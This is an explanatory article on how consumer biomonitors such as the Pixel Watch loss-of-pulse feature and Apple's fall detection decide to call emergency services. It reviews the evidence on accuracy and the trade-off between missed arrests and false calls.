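# Who decides when a health device acts: governing life-critical decisions by consumer biomonitors

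## What can a consumer health device decide without a person?

A consumer biomonitor is a device that people wear or keep at home to measure their own bodies. The most familiar example is the smartwatch, which tracks heart rate by shining light into the skin and movement with sensors like those in a phone. For years, these watches only displayed numbers. Some now also call emergency services when the wearer appears to have collapsed and does not respond, and since 2024 Google has sold a watch that makes this call when it cannot detect a pulse. Other devices, mostly older and mostly medical, deliver a drug or an electric shock.

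A device "decides" only in the sense that its software compares measurements with a rule that somebody wrote or trained beforehand, then acts without anyone approving that step. Three parties are involved in the decision. The wearer is the person the device monitors, who may not be the person who bought it. The maker is the company that designs the device, sets its thresholds and updates its software. The dispatcher takes the call at the emergency call centre and decides what help to send.

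### Cardiac arrest, heart attack and stroke

These conditions differ greatly in how much time they leave a person and how well that person can answer an alarm, though people confuse them in everyday speech.

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, usually because its electrical system has failed. The person loses consciousness within seconds and can't call for help or cancel a call. They die within minutes unless someone starts chest compressions or delivers a shock, so survival depends on other people noticing. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) cites an estimate that between half and three quarters of cardiac arrests outside hospital happen with nobody there to witness them. About half of the people in these unwitnessed cases receive no resuscitation.

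In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, which begins to die, though the heart usually keeps beating. The person is usually awake, often with pain or pressure in the chest, and can call for help. Doctors have longer to act than in a cardiac arrest, but muscle continues to die in the meantime, and a heart attack can itself cause a cardiac arrest. The wearer can respond to an alarm but may dismiss it, because people readily mistake chest pain for indigestion.

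In a stroke, a blood vessel in the brain becomes blocked or bursts, and brain tissue dies. Treatment works best when it starts early, within hours at most for many patients. The person may be conscious but unable to speak, use one arm, or recognize that anything is wrong. An unanswered alarm could therefore mean a stroke, or only that the wearer didn't feel the watch vibrate through a thick sleeve, and a tap on the "I'm OK" button is weak evidence that the wearer is well.

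These differences limit which signs a device can use to trigger an automatic call. A test that looks for no pulse, no movement and no reply suits cardiac arrest well. Most people having a heart attack or a stroke would not trigger it, because they have a pulse and can usually move. A heart attack would meet the test only after it had caused cardiac arrest.

### Informing, summoning and treating

Some automatic devices notify the wearer and leave any further action to them, others call for help, and others treat the body directly. A mistaken notification worries the wearer and may lead to a doctor's visit. A mistaken call also takes up a dispatcher's time and may send an ambulance to someone who is asleep. A mistaken treatment can injure the wearer.

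In the table below, "atrial fibrillation" means an irregular heart rhythm in which the upper chambers beat out of step with the lower ones. A defibrillator delivers an electric shock to stop a chaotic rhythm so that a normal one can resume.

| Product | What sets it off | What it does | How people obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm and heart-rate notifications | Signs of atrial fibrillation, or a resting heart rate outside set limits | Informs | Buy freely |
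| Fall and crash detection | A violent movement or impact, with no cancellation | Summons | Buy freely |
| Loss-of-pulse detection | No pulse, no movement, no reply | Summons | Buy freely |
| Implanted heart-attack alarm | An electrical change in the heart that suggests a blocked artery | Informs | Prescription and surgery |
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose readings every few minutes | Treats | Generally prescription |
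| Home defibrillator | A rhythm that a shock can correct, once somebody has attached the pads | Treats | Some models freely, depending on the country |
| Implanted defibrillator | A dangerously fast or chaotic rhythm | Treats | Prescription and surgery |

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example of a closed loop because the system measures the body and adjusts the dose without a person approving each step. The home defibrillator is unusual because it is a treatment device that a member of the public can buy. But someone still has to fetch it and attach it, and on many models that person also presses the button to deliver the shock.

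A doctor chooses the patients for other devices that deliver treatment, but nobody examines the buyer of a watch. Instead, the maker specifies who the watch is for in its statement of intended use, which names the product's purpose and users.

The same level of action can leave a person with different amounts of control. A diagram by Koen Cobbaert in the textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates direct control, where the device waits for a person, from supervisory control, where it acts alone and a person can intervene. In the remaining case, nobody can intervene in time. Fall detection is under supervisory control if the wearer trips but stays conscious. If the same fall knocks the wearer out and nobody else is near, there is no control, although the software has not changed.

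### What the makers claim, and what they disclaim

Apple's newest watch has a better heart-rate sensor, but its automatic calls are still limited to falls and crashes. At the launch of the Series 12 on 9 September, Apple (2026) advertised the most accurate heart-rate sensing in any wearable, a "readiness score" and continued support for Fall Detection. The sensor now takes a reading every five seconds, sixty times as often as on the previous model, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Watch Series 12 announced*. None of the upgrades Tom's Guide lists is a new detector of medical emergencies. Blaze Media describes how the calls work for both falls and crashes: when the sensors register a hard impact, the watch warns that it is about to call, then places the call unless the wearer dismisses the alert.

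Apple's support page on heart notifications states that "Apple Watch cannot detect heart attacks" and tells anyone with chest pain, pressure or tightness to call the emergency services immediately. The watch's rhythm notifications can warn only of a risk of stroke, possibly years ahead. Untreated atrial fibrillation can lead to blood clots and so to stroke, and a notification may prompt treatment that prevents one. The watch checks the rhythm only occasionally, and Apple does not design the feature for people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* reports that Apple disclaims any use of its separate high blood pressure notifications in diagnosing or managing stroke or blood clots. Experts quoted in the article worry about "false reassurance", because a wearer who gets no alert may conclude that nothing is wrong.

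*Loss of Pulse Detection* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2024) introduced an opt-in feature for Google's Pixel Watch 3 that calls for help when the watch finds neither a pulse nor movement and the wearer does not respond. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in February 2025 (Shi, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection has received U.S. FDA clearance*). The Google store lists it as a feature of the current Pixel Watch 5. In *Google PM says the Pixel Watch 5 is like an 'airbag on your wrist'* (2026), an interview with the product's developers, Tom's Guide remarks that no other brand has copied it yet.

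Google's instructions for use, *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), state that the feature is not intended to catch every event, that the watch gathers the necessary data only while the wearer is still, and that the absence of an alert does not mean that nothing has happened. Google excludes people under 22 and people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease. The watch cannot tell whether a lost pulse results from cardiac arrest, respiratory failure, overdose or poisoning, and the instructions do not claim that it can detect a heart attack or a stroke. The feature switches itself off when the wearer travels outside the sixteen countries listed on Google's help page.

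In August 2026 Google added a second automatic call. *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing* (Rudrapatna and Gadh, 2026) describes Breathing Emergency Detection, which looks for signs that blood oxygen has dropped dangerously, as it may in choking, severe pneumonia or an accidental overdose. If the wearer ignores a vibration and then a 30-second countdown, the watch or the connected phone calls for help. Google offers the feature in several European countries, and the FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it. To avoid confusion with sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), the feature stops detecting emergencies once the wearer has been asleep for 30 minutes. It may well miss an overdose in bed as a result, which is a serious gap for a device advertised with overdose in mind.

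The rest of the autumn's new features only inform the user. Google's new health and safety tools went live on 24 September (Weaver, 2026, *Our new health and safety tools are live*). They include monthly estimates of trends in blood pressure and in insulin resistance, the body's reduced response to insulin. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) warns that both estimates are for general wellness, are not real-time clinical readings, and should not be used to adjust medication. The insulin resistance feature is therefore unrelated to automated insulin delivery, except that both concern insulin.

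### Sensitivity, specificity and the calls that should not happen

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a device detects, and specificity is the share of periods without an emergency in which it raises no alarm.

Suppose 1,000 people each wear a watch for 100 days, a total of 100,000 days of wear, and ten of them have a cardiac arrest. (Ten is far too many for an ordinary population, but it gives whole numbers.) The watch detects seven of the ten arrests, so its sensitivity is 70 percent, and the other three people get no call. Nothing is wrong on the other 99,990 days of wear, but the watch raises an alarm on 100 of them, so its specificity, counted by the day, is 99.9 percent.

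Those 100 alarms are false alarms, whether or not anyone cancels them. If the wearers cancel 90, the other ten reach the emergency services as errant calls. Dispatchers then receive 17 calls, seven of them real. With a more realistic number of arrests, the real calls would fall towards zero while the errant calls stayed at ten, so a device with nearly perfect specificity can still make mostly errant calls.

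In its instructions, Google reports a sensitivity of 69.3 percent across 135 people, falling to 64.5 percent after an adjustment for performance following a simulated collapse. The watch therefore missed roughly a third of the test events. These figures do not measure performance in real arrests, which are rare and too dangerous to induce. Rudrapatna and Gadh describe tests in which stunt actors wore tourniquets to cut off the pulse and then fell over.

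Google reports one errant call per 7.75 years of wear, or one in about 2,830 days, which matches the 99.965 percent daily specificity in the same document. The confidence interval beside that figure, 99.980 to 99.999 percent, cannot be right because it lies entirely above the estimate. A misplaced digit is the likely explanation, since a single errant call in that many days would put the lower bound near 99.80 percent. The rate therefore seems to rest on one call, and the true rate could be several times higher or much lower. The rate excludes check-ins that wearers dismissed before any call.

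### The choices behind an automatic call

Engineers and their medical advisers decide what counts as an emergency, and which bodily events deserve which response, long before any particular wearer falls ill. According to Apple's information for doctors, an Apple Watch notifies its wearer when the heart rate rises above 120 beats a minute or falls below 40 during ten minutes of apparent inactivity, and the wearer can change those limits. Google's software treats a loss of pulse as a reason to place a call.

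A device that calls for help also needs a threshold for how sure it must be before it acts. With the same sensors and software, a looser threshold detects more cardiac arrests but also causes more mistaken emergency calls. Jake Sunshine, a Google researcher, told Tom's Guide that the company wanted neither to annoy users nor to overburden emergency services, which he called "precious public assets". That aim is reasonable, but it means weighing one person's chance of rescue against other people's need for an ambulance. The instructions for loss-of-pulse detection describe a switch that lets the wearer turn it on or off, but no setting for its sensitivity.

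Google's watch gives the wearer a grace period of about 35 seconds between the local alarm and the emergency call. For about 15 seconds after the watch vibrates, the wearer can cancel the call with a tap or by moving their wrist. A loud 20-second countdown follows, during which only a tap on the screen cancels it. A longer grace period would spare dispatchers some mistaken calls but delay help for an unconscious wearer.

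It is harder to say whom the device serves. The wearer wants to survive, and probably also wants to avoid the embarrassment of an unneeded ambulance. The dispatcher has other callers waiting. The maker wants to sell watches and improve its software, and Google stores heart-rate and movement data from suspected losses of pulse, which it promises not to sell or use for advertising. The buyer may not be the wearer. A son might buy the watch for his mother because she has coronary artery disease, even though Google does not intend the feature for people with her condition.

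## How does a device conclude that its wearer is dying?

A watch monitors the heart indirectly, using a light sensor to measure blood volume in the small vessels of the skin beneath it, which rises slightly with each heartbeat. This method is called photoplethysmography. If the sensor stops detecting these changes, the wearer may be in cardiac arrest, but the watch may also have slipped, or the wearer may have fallen asleep on that arm. A pulse detector has only a minute or two to rule out these ordinary explanations before it places a call.

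### From a missing pulse to a phone call

Shah and Sunshine describe three sensor tests that Google's watch applies in sequence. The first requires a sudden, large drop in the pulsing part of the green-light signal while the motion sensor shows that the arm is still. The watch already uses the green light to count the heart rate, so this test uses little extra battery power and can run in the background. If the signal passes, a classifier estimates the probability that the wearer has just gone from having a pulse to having none. The classifier is a small neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it uses 528 quantities calculated from the light and motion signals (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse*, 2026). Finally, the watch switches on more lights and light detectors, at other wavelengths and settings, to check for a weak pulse that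 the green light missed.

Google designed these tests to finish in less than a minute, and the wearer doesn't notice them. The two check-ins of the grace period begin only after the tests end. They let the wearer refuse the call, but they also help with diagnosis. A person without circulation can't turn a wrist on purpose, so a reply is evidence that the wearer still has circulation.

In one of Google's studies, wearers cleared 15 of the 16 check-ins that appeared. The FDA (2025) reports that wearers in ordinary use clear more than 98 percent. So when the sensors alone indicate a lost pulse, they are nearly always wrong, and the feature is usable only because a healthy wearer can respond to the check-in.

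If nobody replies, the watch calls the emergency number and plays a recorded message saying that a wearable has detected a suspected loss of pulse in an unresponsive person, and giving the location. Bystanders can't hear the message, according to Google, but anyone can tap the screen to stop it and talk to the dispatcher through the watch. Including the sensor tests and the 35 seconds of check-ins, the call may start about a minute and a half after the collapse.

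### Stopped hearts and blocked arms

Shah and Sunshine estimate that recording a few hundred real cardiac arrests would take millions of person-years of watch wear, so Google worked with heart specialists whose patients were already scheduled for a test of their implanted defibrillators. In this test, the doctor deliberately sets off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, and the implant delivers a shock to end it. The patients wore a watch during the seconds without a pulse.

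Few people undergo this test, and nobody would prolong it to collect data for a watch, so the engineers recruited volunteers and stopped the blood supply to the wrist with an inflatable tourniquet. This works as a substitute because the sensor measures only the wrist, where the vessels stop pulsing whether the heart has failed or something has closed the artery further up the arm. Google's researchers compared the strength of the signal at the frequencies of a normal pulse and found no significant difference between the patients and the volunteers. This supports the substitution but does not prove it, because the comparison covered only one feature of the signal and a statistical test can miss a real difference.

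Blocking blood flow to the arm also leaves the rest of the body unaffected, so a volunteer breathes normally and can keep still on request. Some people in cardiac arrest gasp or jerk for a time, and Fitbit's summary lists hand and finger movements during the pulseless period among the factors that limit detection.

Demirel and colleagues, an academic group who used the same method, point out that a cuff lets researchers study healthy people who are awake, whereas patients in an operating theatre have usually received anaesthetics and other drugs that alter the blood vessels. The group inflated a cuff on the arms of 20 volunteers for up to five minutes and used ultrasound to confirm that the blood had stopped flowing. Their software distinguished a lost pulse from a normal one, and from a watch that nobody was wearing, with up to 97.1 percent accuracy, but it also made one false detection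 an hour. A classifier needs other checks around it because no emergency service could accept 24 false calls a day from each watch.

Google had far more data to train on. It lists 99 people whose blood flow to the arm was blocked, and more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hundreds of people going about their lives with no loss of pulse. The engineers used each participant's data for only one of training, tuning or testing, so that the algorithm could not score well by recognising people from earlier data. They froze the algorithm before the final test. Demirel and colleagues object that Google's data, like the data behind other published detectors, remain private, so outsiders cannot check how well the methods work on other people.

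### The results in Nature

*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 67.23 percent (confidence interval 64.32 to 70.05 percent) in volunteers whose blood flow to the arm was blocked. The researchers tested the finished algorithm prospectively, on new events rather than old recordings.

The watch caught about two in three of the sudden losses of pulse that the researchers staged at the wrist. The narrow interval around that figure accounts only for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of simulated events, not for the difference between a blocked arm and a dying person, so sensitivity in real arrests could lie well outside it. The figure also applies only to people who are wearing the watch with the feature enabled and a working phone connection, so it excludes arrests that happen while the watch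 is charging.

The other main result is one unintentional emergency call in 21.67 years of wear, added up across two studies of everyday use. It shows that errant calls are uncommon among volunteers like those in the studies. It can't show how uncommon. Like the rate of one in 7.75 years in Google's instructions, it rests on a single call, probably the same one, and a standard calculation gives a range from about one call in four years to one in more than eight hundred. (Fitbit's summary gives the lower bound for daily specificity as 99.804 percent, which confirms the misprint in those instructions.)

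In its summary, Fitbit reports an average of one call per 75 person-years of ordinary use. That figure includes all calls, and Fitbit does not say how many were for wearers in cardiac arrest.

### Arrests that doctors induced

The Dutch research programme DETECT has tested a wristband, Corsano Health's CardioWatch, on larger numbers of real cardiac arrests, most of them brief and deliberately induced. *Design of the DETECT project* describes four phases that lead from hospital procedures to use at home.

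In DETECT-1, patients wore the band during procedures in which doctors briefly stop the circulation, such as replacing a heart valve through a catheter. The algorithm applies fixed rules about the height and shape of the pulse wave. *Just in time* (Somani and Rogers, 2024), a commentary on the trial, praises the transparency of these rules and reports 98 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity. It also notes that the band raised nine false alarms per 100 hours, slightly more than two a day, even though study staff had helped to fit it.

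Google calculates its specificity of 99.965 percent over whole days. DETECT's 99.9 percent must refer to much shorter stretches of signal, because a device with two false alarms a day would have a daily specificity near zero. Comparing two products on specificity therefore requires knowing the unit behind each figure.

DETECT-1b tested an existing algorithm on patients whose data had not been used to build it, which is called external validation. Edgar, Scholte and colleagues published the study in *Automated Cardiac Arrest Detection Using Wrist-Worn Photoplethysmography*, a three-page letter of April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Wrist-Derived Photoplethysmography Can Accurately ID Cardiac Arrest* (2026), the patients were having a defibrillator implanted under the skin or undergoing ablation, in which doctors destroy small areas of heart tissue that cause dangerous rhythms. Doctors induced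 59 arrests in 49 patients, and the wristband detected 92 percent of the arrests, with nine false positives in about 125 hours.

The band raised 33 alerts while the heart was not in an arrest rhythm, but the researchers counted only nine as false alarms because they judged the other 24 clinically relevant. The share of correct alarms is 86 percent if those 24 are not counted as errors and about 62 percent if they are. Excluding them may be reasonable, since a patient's blood flow can collapse without one of the rhythms the researchers were looking for. A dispatcher would still want to know whether a device's maker had counted such alerts as errors.

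Neither percentage would apply at home, because these patients had 59 arrests in about five days of recording, while a healthy wearer may never have one.

Part of the gap between the Dutch band's 92 percent and Google's 67 percent probably reflects where each team set its threshold, so the figures don't show that the Dutch band has the better sensor. Google's algorithm detects an event only when the wearer is still and several tests agree, which makes it miss some. The DETECT algorithm raised alarms much more readily, on patients who were lying down and often sedated.

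### Arrests that nobody induced

Valve replacements and defibrillator tests stop circulation abruptly. Many real arrests develop more slowly, and researchers have begun to study these in intensive care patients as doctors withdraw life support.

Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, describe an 82-year-old man with a severe brain haemorrhage. With his family's agreement, doctors withdrew life support, and the researchers placed a Samsung watch on his wrist about 40 minutes later. They ran their algorithm on the recording only after his death, partly because a live alarm could have distressed the family. The algorithm identified the arrest when his average blood pressure had fallen to 9 mmHg, about a tenth of a healthy value, though a hospital sensor was still picking up 28 faint pulses a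 minute. Van den Beuken and colleagues count this as a correct detection, arguing that waiting for complete standstill would waste time that a rescuer could use.

*Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, a larger DETECT study from July 2026, included 44 patients who wore the CardioWatch until they died. The researchers adjusted the algorithm on 21 patients and tested it on the other 23, where it detected all 23 arrests with one false positive. With so few patients, true sensitivity could be as low as 82 percent. The typical detection came at an average blood pressure of 30 mmHg, much earlier in the decline than in the Samsung case. When circulation fails gradually, cardiac arrest has no single obvious starting point, so each team has to choose how little blood flow counts as an arrest. Medical Dialogues'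 *Wristband Wearable Shows High Accuracy in Detecting Cardiac Arrest, Suggests Study* adds that the researchers refined the algorithm retrospectively and that all the patients were sedated, so movement barely affected the signal.

All 44 had a non-shockable arrest, one in which the heart's rhythm will not respond to a defibrillator. This matters for Google's watch because one such rhythm, pulseless electrical activity, may be the most common in unwitnessed sudden arrests, according to Somani and Rogers. The heart's electrical signals continue, but it pumps too little blood to produce a pulse. Google's first sensor test requires a sudden drop, and both its defibrillator patients and its volunteers with tourniquets lost their pulses suddenly. The watch may do worse with a pulse that fades over several minutes, but the published results do not show whether it does.

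Outside hospital, the evidence consists of single cases. Nobody appears to have published a series of real arrests in which a watch's pulse detector raised the alarm, or even one fully documented rescue that began with such an alarm. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable*, report what they believe to be the first real arrest in daily life found in a wristband's data. A 64-year-old man with heart failure was cycling alone when his heart went into ventricular fibrillation. His implanted defibrillator shocked him, he woke, and he went home by himself. He was wearing the wristband, a CardioWatch, for a study of false alarms, and it was not connected to a live alarm.

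Afterwards, a data scientist who did not know about the event ran the algorithm on the recording, and it marked an arrest lasting 40 seconds. The motion sensor showed the fall eight to ten seconds after the pulse disappeared, which is about how long a person stays conscious without blood flow to the brain. The case shows that a wrist sensor can register a true arrest during exercise, when movement usually spoils the signal. But a single case is little evidence of how often the algorithm would detect an arrest, and the researchers have yet to report how many false alarms it raised in the same study.

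In the clearest case of a watch helping to save someone in cardiac arrest, the watch did not detect the arrest. *Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes a 69-year-old man who collapsed while running on a dead-end road, hidden behind a hedge. His Apple Watch detected a hard fall and alerted his family and the emergency services. Relatives reached him and started chest compressions six or seven minutes after the collapse, and an ambulance crew arrived about a minute and a half later. He needed four shocks and recovered fully. The people who found him, using the location the watch provided, were the ones who concluded that his heart had stopped.

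The same feature probably would not have helped a man whose heart stopped in bed. Fall detection works only when the wearer falls, while pulse detection requires the wearer to be still and the optical signal to be clean, so they tend to miss different people. The DETECT group has therefore built a model to recognize the particular way people collapse in cardiac arrest. *A machine learning model to detect falls mimicking cardiac arrest-related collapse* (2026) describes the model, which the group trained on collapses acted out by healthy volunteers.

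### Whose pulses the tests covered

Dark skin absorbs more of the green light that a watch sends into the wrist, which weakens the signal. A pulse detector may then interpret the weak signal as a missing pulse and raise a false alarm, or reject it as unusable and miss a cardiac arrest.

Shah and Sunshine write that Google designed the algorithm so that its sensitivity would not differ appreciably by skin tone. Fitbit's summary only partly supports this. Just four of the 135 people in the main study were in the two darkest shades of the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and a smaller study of 21 people had none. Four people are too few to reveal even a large difference. The summary also groups participants by skin colour measured with an instrument, and 35 of the 135 are in class 6. This would be the darkest class if the numbering follows the usual order, but the order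 is not given in the summary. The summary gives no sensitivity for any group on either scale, so readers cannot use it to check Google's claim.

Google's stated intended use for the feature excludes people whom doctors already consider at high risk of sudden cardiac death. This is partly because a failing heart produces a weaker pulse and a person at high risk may need a prescribed monitor that works continuously, which a watch does not. The instructions also list groups in which Google has not tested the feature, including pregnant women and people with sickle cell disease, cognitive impairment or poor blood flow to the wrist.

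Even so, the exclusion removes many of the people most likely to need the feature. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues instead name high-risk patients without an implanted defibrillator as a target group for their band. *Rationale and design of the BECA project* describes another Dutch project's plan to have patients at high risk of cardiac arrest wear its device. Until such studies publish results, a maker has little basis for promising these patients anything, and the exclusion reflects that. The exclusion also affects who bears legal responsibility when a device fails.

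However, a rule based on diagnosis cannot separate healthy hearts from those with undiagnosed disease. The runner in the Apple case had asthma and another lung condition on record, but no known heart disease. In hospital, doctors found two badly diseased coronary arteries and scars from earlier heart attacks. Nothing in his medical record on the day he collapsed would have placed him outside Google's intended use. Somani and Rogers note that sudden death may be the first sign of heart disease in up to half of the people it kills.

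### Why a heart attack is harder to detect

The pulse usually continues during a heart attack, so a device that only checks for a pulse will usually miss the attack. The signs appear in the heart's electrical signal, particularly the ST segment, the short stretch of each beat between the contraction of the main pumping chambers and their electrical recovery. This segment is nearly level on a normal trace, but tends to shift up or down when a blocked artery deprives the heart muscle of oxygen.

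The AngelMed Guardian, which the FDA approved in 2018, monitors this segment from inside the body. A surgeon places a unit the size of a pacemaker under the skin of the chest and runs a wire into the heart. The device compares each reading with the patient's baseline from the previous day, because ST segments differ from person to person. If a large shift persists, the implant vibrates and a separate pager sounds and flashes. The patient then has to call for help.

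In *Implantable Cardiac Alert System for Early Recognition of ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2019), Gibson, Holmes and colleagues reported the ALERTS trial, which tested whether these alarms did any good. They enrolled 907 people who had already had a heart attack or a similar episode and remained at high risk. All of them received the implant, but a random half had the alarms switched off for the first six months. Because both groups had the same surgery and recordings, any difference between them should come from the alarms.

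The main measure combined three bad outcomes: death from a cardiac or unexplained cause, a new heart attack that left lasting electrical signs of damage, and arrival at hospital more than two hours after the device detected a blockage. At least one of these happened to 3.8 percent of patients with alarms and 4.9 percent of those without, a difference too small to rule out chance, so the trial missed its main goal.

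Another result looked much better. When the researchers counted events over a longer window, patients with active alarms typically reached hospital 51 minutes after detection, against 30.6 hours for the others. The difference is real but somewhat overstates the device's benefit. For patients whose alarms were off, the delay was measured from an electrical change that nobody had told them about, and some may have felt no symptoms. The trial gives good reason to think that an alarm brings people to hospital sooner, but no firm evidence that more of them survive.

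A watch is much less able to do the same job. Some models can record the heart's electrical signal, but only while the wearer holds a finger of the other hand against the metal for about half a minute, so they cannot monitor it continuously. The recording shows the heart from one angle, whereas hospitals use twelve because a blockage in one part of the heart can leave the signal from another angle almost unchanged. Exercise, a change of posture and older heart damage can also shift the ST segment. Even the implant, with its fixed wire and daily baseline, only alerts the patient, who decides whether to call for help.

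### Why a stroke is harder still

A stroke often weakens one side of the body, so some researchers have tried to detect strokes by fitting a motion sensor to each wrist and checking whether one arm moves much less than the other. Messé, Kasner and colleagues tested this method on hospital patients in *Derivation and Validation of an Algorithm to Detect Stroke Using Arm Accelerometry Data* (2023). They built the algorithm on one set of patients and checked it on another set of 33 people with a recent stroke that had weakened one side and 167 people without a stroke.

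Faster detection came with more false alarms. At one setting, the algorithm recognised a stroke after a median of 15 minutes, with 3.6 false alarms per patient per day. At a more cautious setting, it took a median of 29 minutes, with 1.1 false alarms per patient per day.

An algorithm that looks for strokes by comparing the two arms will often find differences in healthy people, who carry shopping in one hand or sleep on one side for hours. A missing pulse, if the reading is correct, is incompatible with life, but no difference between the arms proves a stroke, so the software has to wait until the imbalance has lasted longer than ordinary behaviour would explain. A single watch cannot make the comparison, and most people wear only one. Even a pair of sensors would miss strokes that affect speech, sight or balance but not the arms.

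The check-in that catches false alarms from Google's pulse detector is also less useful for strokes, because a person having a stroke may be able to answer it without realising that anything is wrong. In hospital, a nurse can respond to each alarm by asking the patient to raise both arms. Someone who lives alone would get about one false alarm a day even on the more cautious setting, with nobody there to make that check.

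## How many false alarms is one rescue worth?

The right threshold for detecting cardiac arrest depends on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to send an ambulance to someone who is asleep. Tests can show how many arrests a threshold would detect and how many false emergency calls it would cause, but not how to weigh one against the other. Anyone who sets a threshold makes that judgment, even if they think of it as a technical choice.

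### When a call is worth placing

Suppose the watch has finished its tests and the software estimates the probability of a real emergency as p. Let B be the benefit of a justified call, compared with placing no call, and let C be the cost of an errant one. On average, calling gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It does more good than harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

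p > C / (B + C)

If a justified call does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1 percent, so the watch should call even when there is a 98 percent chance that nothing is wrong. If the good is only nine times the harm, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Better sensors give a better estimate of p, but no sensor measures B or C. They are also hard to express in the same unit, since B is mostly the wearer's chance of survival and C is mostly time taken from dispatchers, ambulance crews and other callers.

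The rule applies to each call separately. A watch may place too many calls even if they are worthwhile on average, because the benefit from clear cases can offset the harm from a group of doubtful calls that do more harm than good.

### Errant calls for each arrest detected

Google's published figures imply roughly 70 to 170 errant calls for each cardiac arrest detected. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* (Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of cardiac arrests outside hospital at about 40 to 100 a year for every 100,000 people. If a million people wore a watch for a year, 400 to 1,000 of them would have an arrest, and a watch with 67 percent sensitivity would detect about 270 to 670. At the *Nature* study's rate of one errant call per 21.67 years of wear, the watches would also make about 46,000 errant calls that year.

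That rate comes from a single call, so the table repeats the calculation at both ends of the rate's 95 percent confidence interval. The last row uses Fitbit's figure for ordinary use, which counts real calls as well as mistaken ones.

| Rate of calls | Calls per million years of wear | Calls per arrest detected |
|---|---|---|
| One per 21.67 years (trial result) | 46,000 | 70 to 170 |
| One per 4 years (worst case) | 250,000 | 370 to 930 |
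| One per 860 years (best case) | 1,200 | 2 to 4 |
| One per 75 years (ordinary use, all calls) | 13,000 | 20 to 50 |

The trial data alone are compatible with two false calls per arrest detected or with more than 900. Fitbit's figure probably better reflects the calls dispatchers now receive.

Every row uses the general population's rate of cardiac arrest, but the rate among wearers is probably lower. Eversdijk and colleagues note that people who use health wearables tend to be young, fit and highly educated. Google also excludes people with known heart disease. If wearers had arrests a quarter as often, the ratios would be about four times as high.

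Detecting an arrest also doesn't guarantee survival. In the Seattle area, according to Shah and Sunshine, 20 percent of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4 percent survive an unwitnessed one. If a watch could raise survival from unwitnessed arrests to the witnessed rate, it would save about one additional person for every six unwitnessed arrests it detected. This is optimistic, because a bystander can start chest compressions at once and a watch can't. The gain also applies only to unwitnessed arrests, which make up about 40 percent of the total in Eversdijk and colleagues' review. On these assumptions, the trial's rate means roughly 1,100 to 2,700 errant calls for each additional survivor.

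Whether that is too many depends on how much time and money each false alarm uses. If each one took ten minutes of a dispatcher's time, an additional survivor would require 180 to 450 hours of work, which most people would consider well spent. But a search and rescue member says in CTV News' *Apple crash detection feature causing false alarms for B.C. Search and Rescue* that a helicopter rescue costs British Columbia upwards of $10,000. If dispatchers sent a helicopter to every false alarm, one additional survivor would cost $11 million to $27 million. No emergency service would send a helicopter to every call, but the comparison shows how much C depends on the checks a dispatcher makes before sending anyone.

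### The cost of waiting for an answer

A grace period allows a maker to use a more sensitive detector and still filter out most of its false alarms. In *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (2026), Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues from the Dutch BECA project measured how long people need to cancel a false alarm. They analysed 416 alarms from 25 people, 14 in their early twenties and 11 aged between 56 and 64. Each person wore a programmable watch from noon until 10 pm. It beeped, vibrated or did both at unpredictable times, and the wearer had to tap the screen as quickly as possible. The two fastest people in each age group earned an extra five euros.

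The median response took just under three seconds. For alarms that included vibration, the researchers estimate that wearers would cancel 98.3 percent within 10 seconds and 99.6 percent within 20. Sound alone was less effective, with 89.4 percent cancelled within 10 seconds, but the watch's beeps were not very loud.

Hup and colleagues then applied these percentages to two existing detectors, the DETECT-1 algorithm and one from HEART-SAFE, the project behind the Samsung watch case. They treated DETECT-1's specificity of 99.9 percent as a per-minute figure. Each detector would raise more than 500 false alarms per wearer per year. A 10-second grace period would reduce these to about nine mistaken calls a year, and a 20-second one to about two.

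Hup and colleagues suspect that even two mistaken calls per wearer per year is too many, and the arithmetic supports them. At that rate, a million wearers would place about two million mistaken calls a year, more than 2,000 for each arrest detected. Each wearer would also have to silence a false alarm more than once a day.

Hup and colleagues start from an estimate that each minute of delay reduces the chance that someone in cardiac arrest will survive to leave hospital by 6 percent, so a 10-second wait reduces it by about 1 percent. This is a relative loss, meaning that 99 of every 100 people who would have survived without the wait still do. Shah and Sunshine cite a steeper loss of 7 to 10 percent for each minute without resuscitation, which would be up to 1.7 percent for 10 seconds.

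On this basis, Hup and colleagues recommend that Google significantly shorten its 35-second grace period. They calculate that waiting 35 seconds instead of 10 to 20 lowers survival by 1.5 to 2.5 percent in relative terms without cancelling significantly more false alarms.

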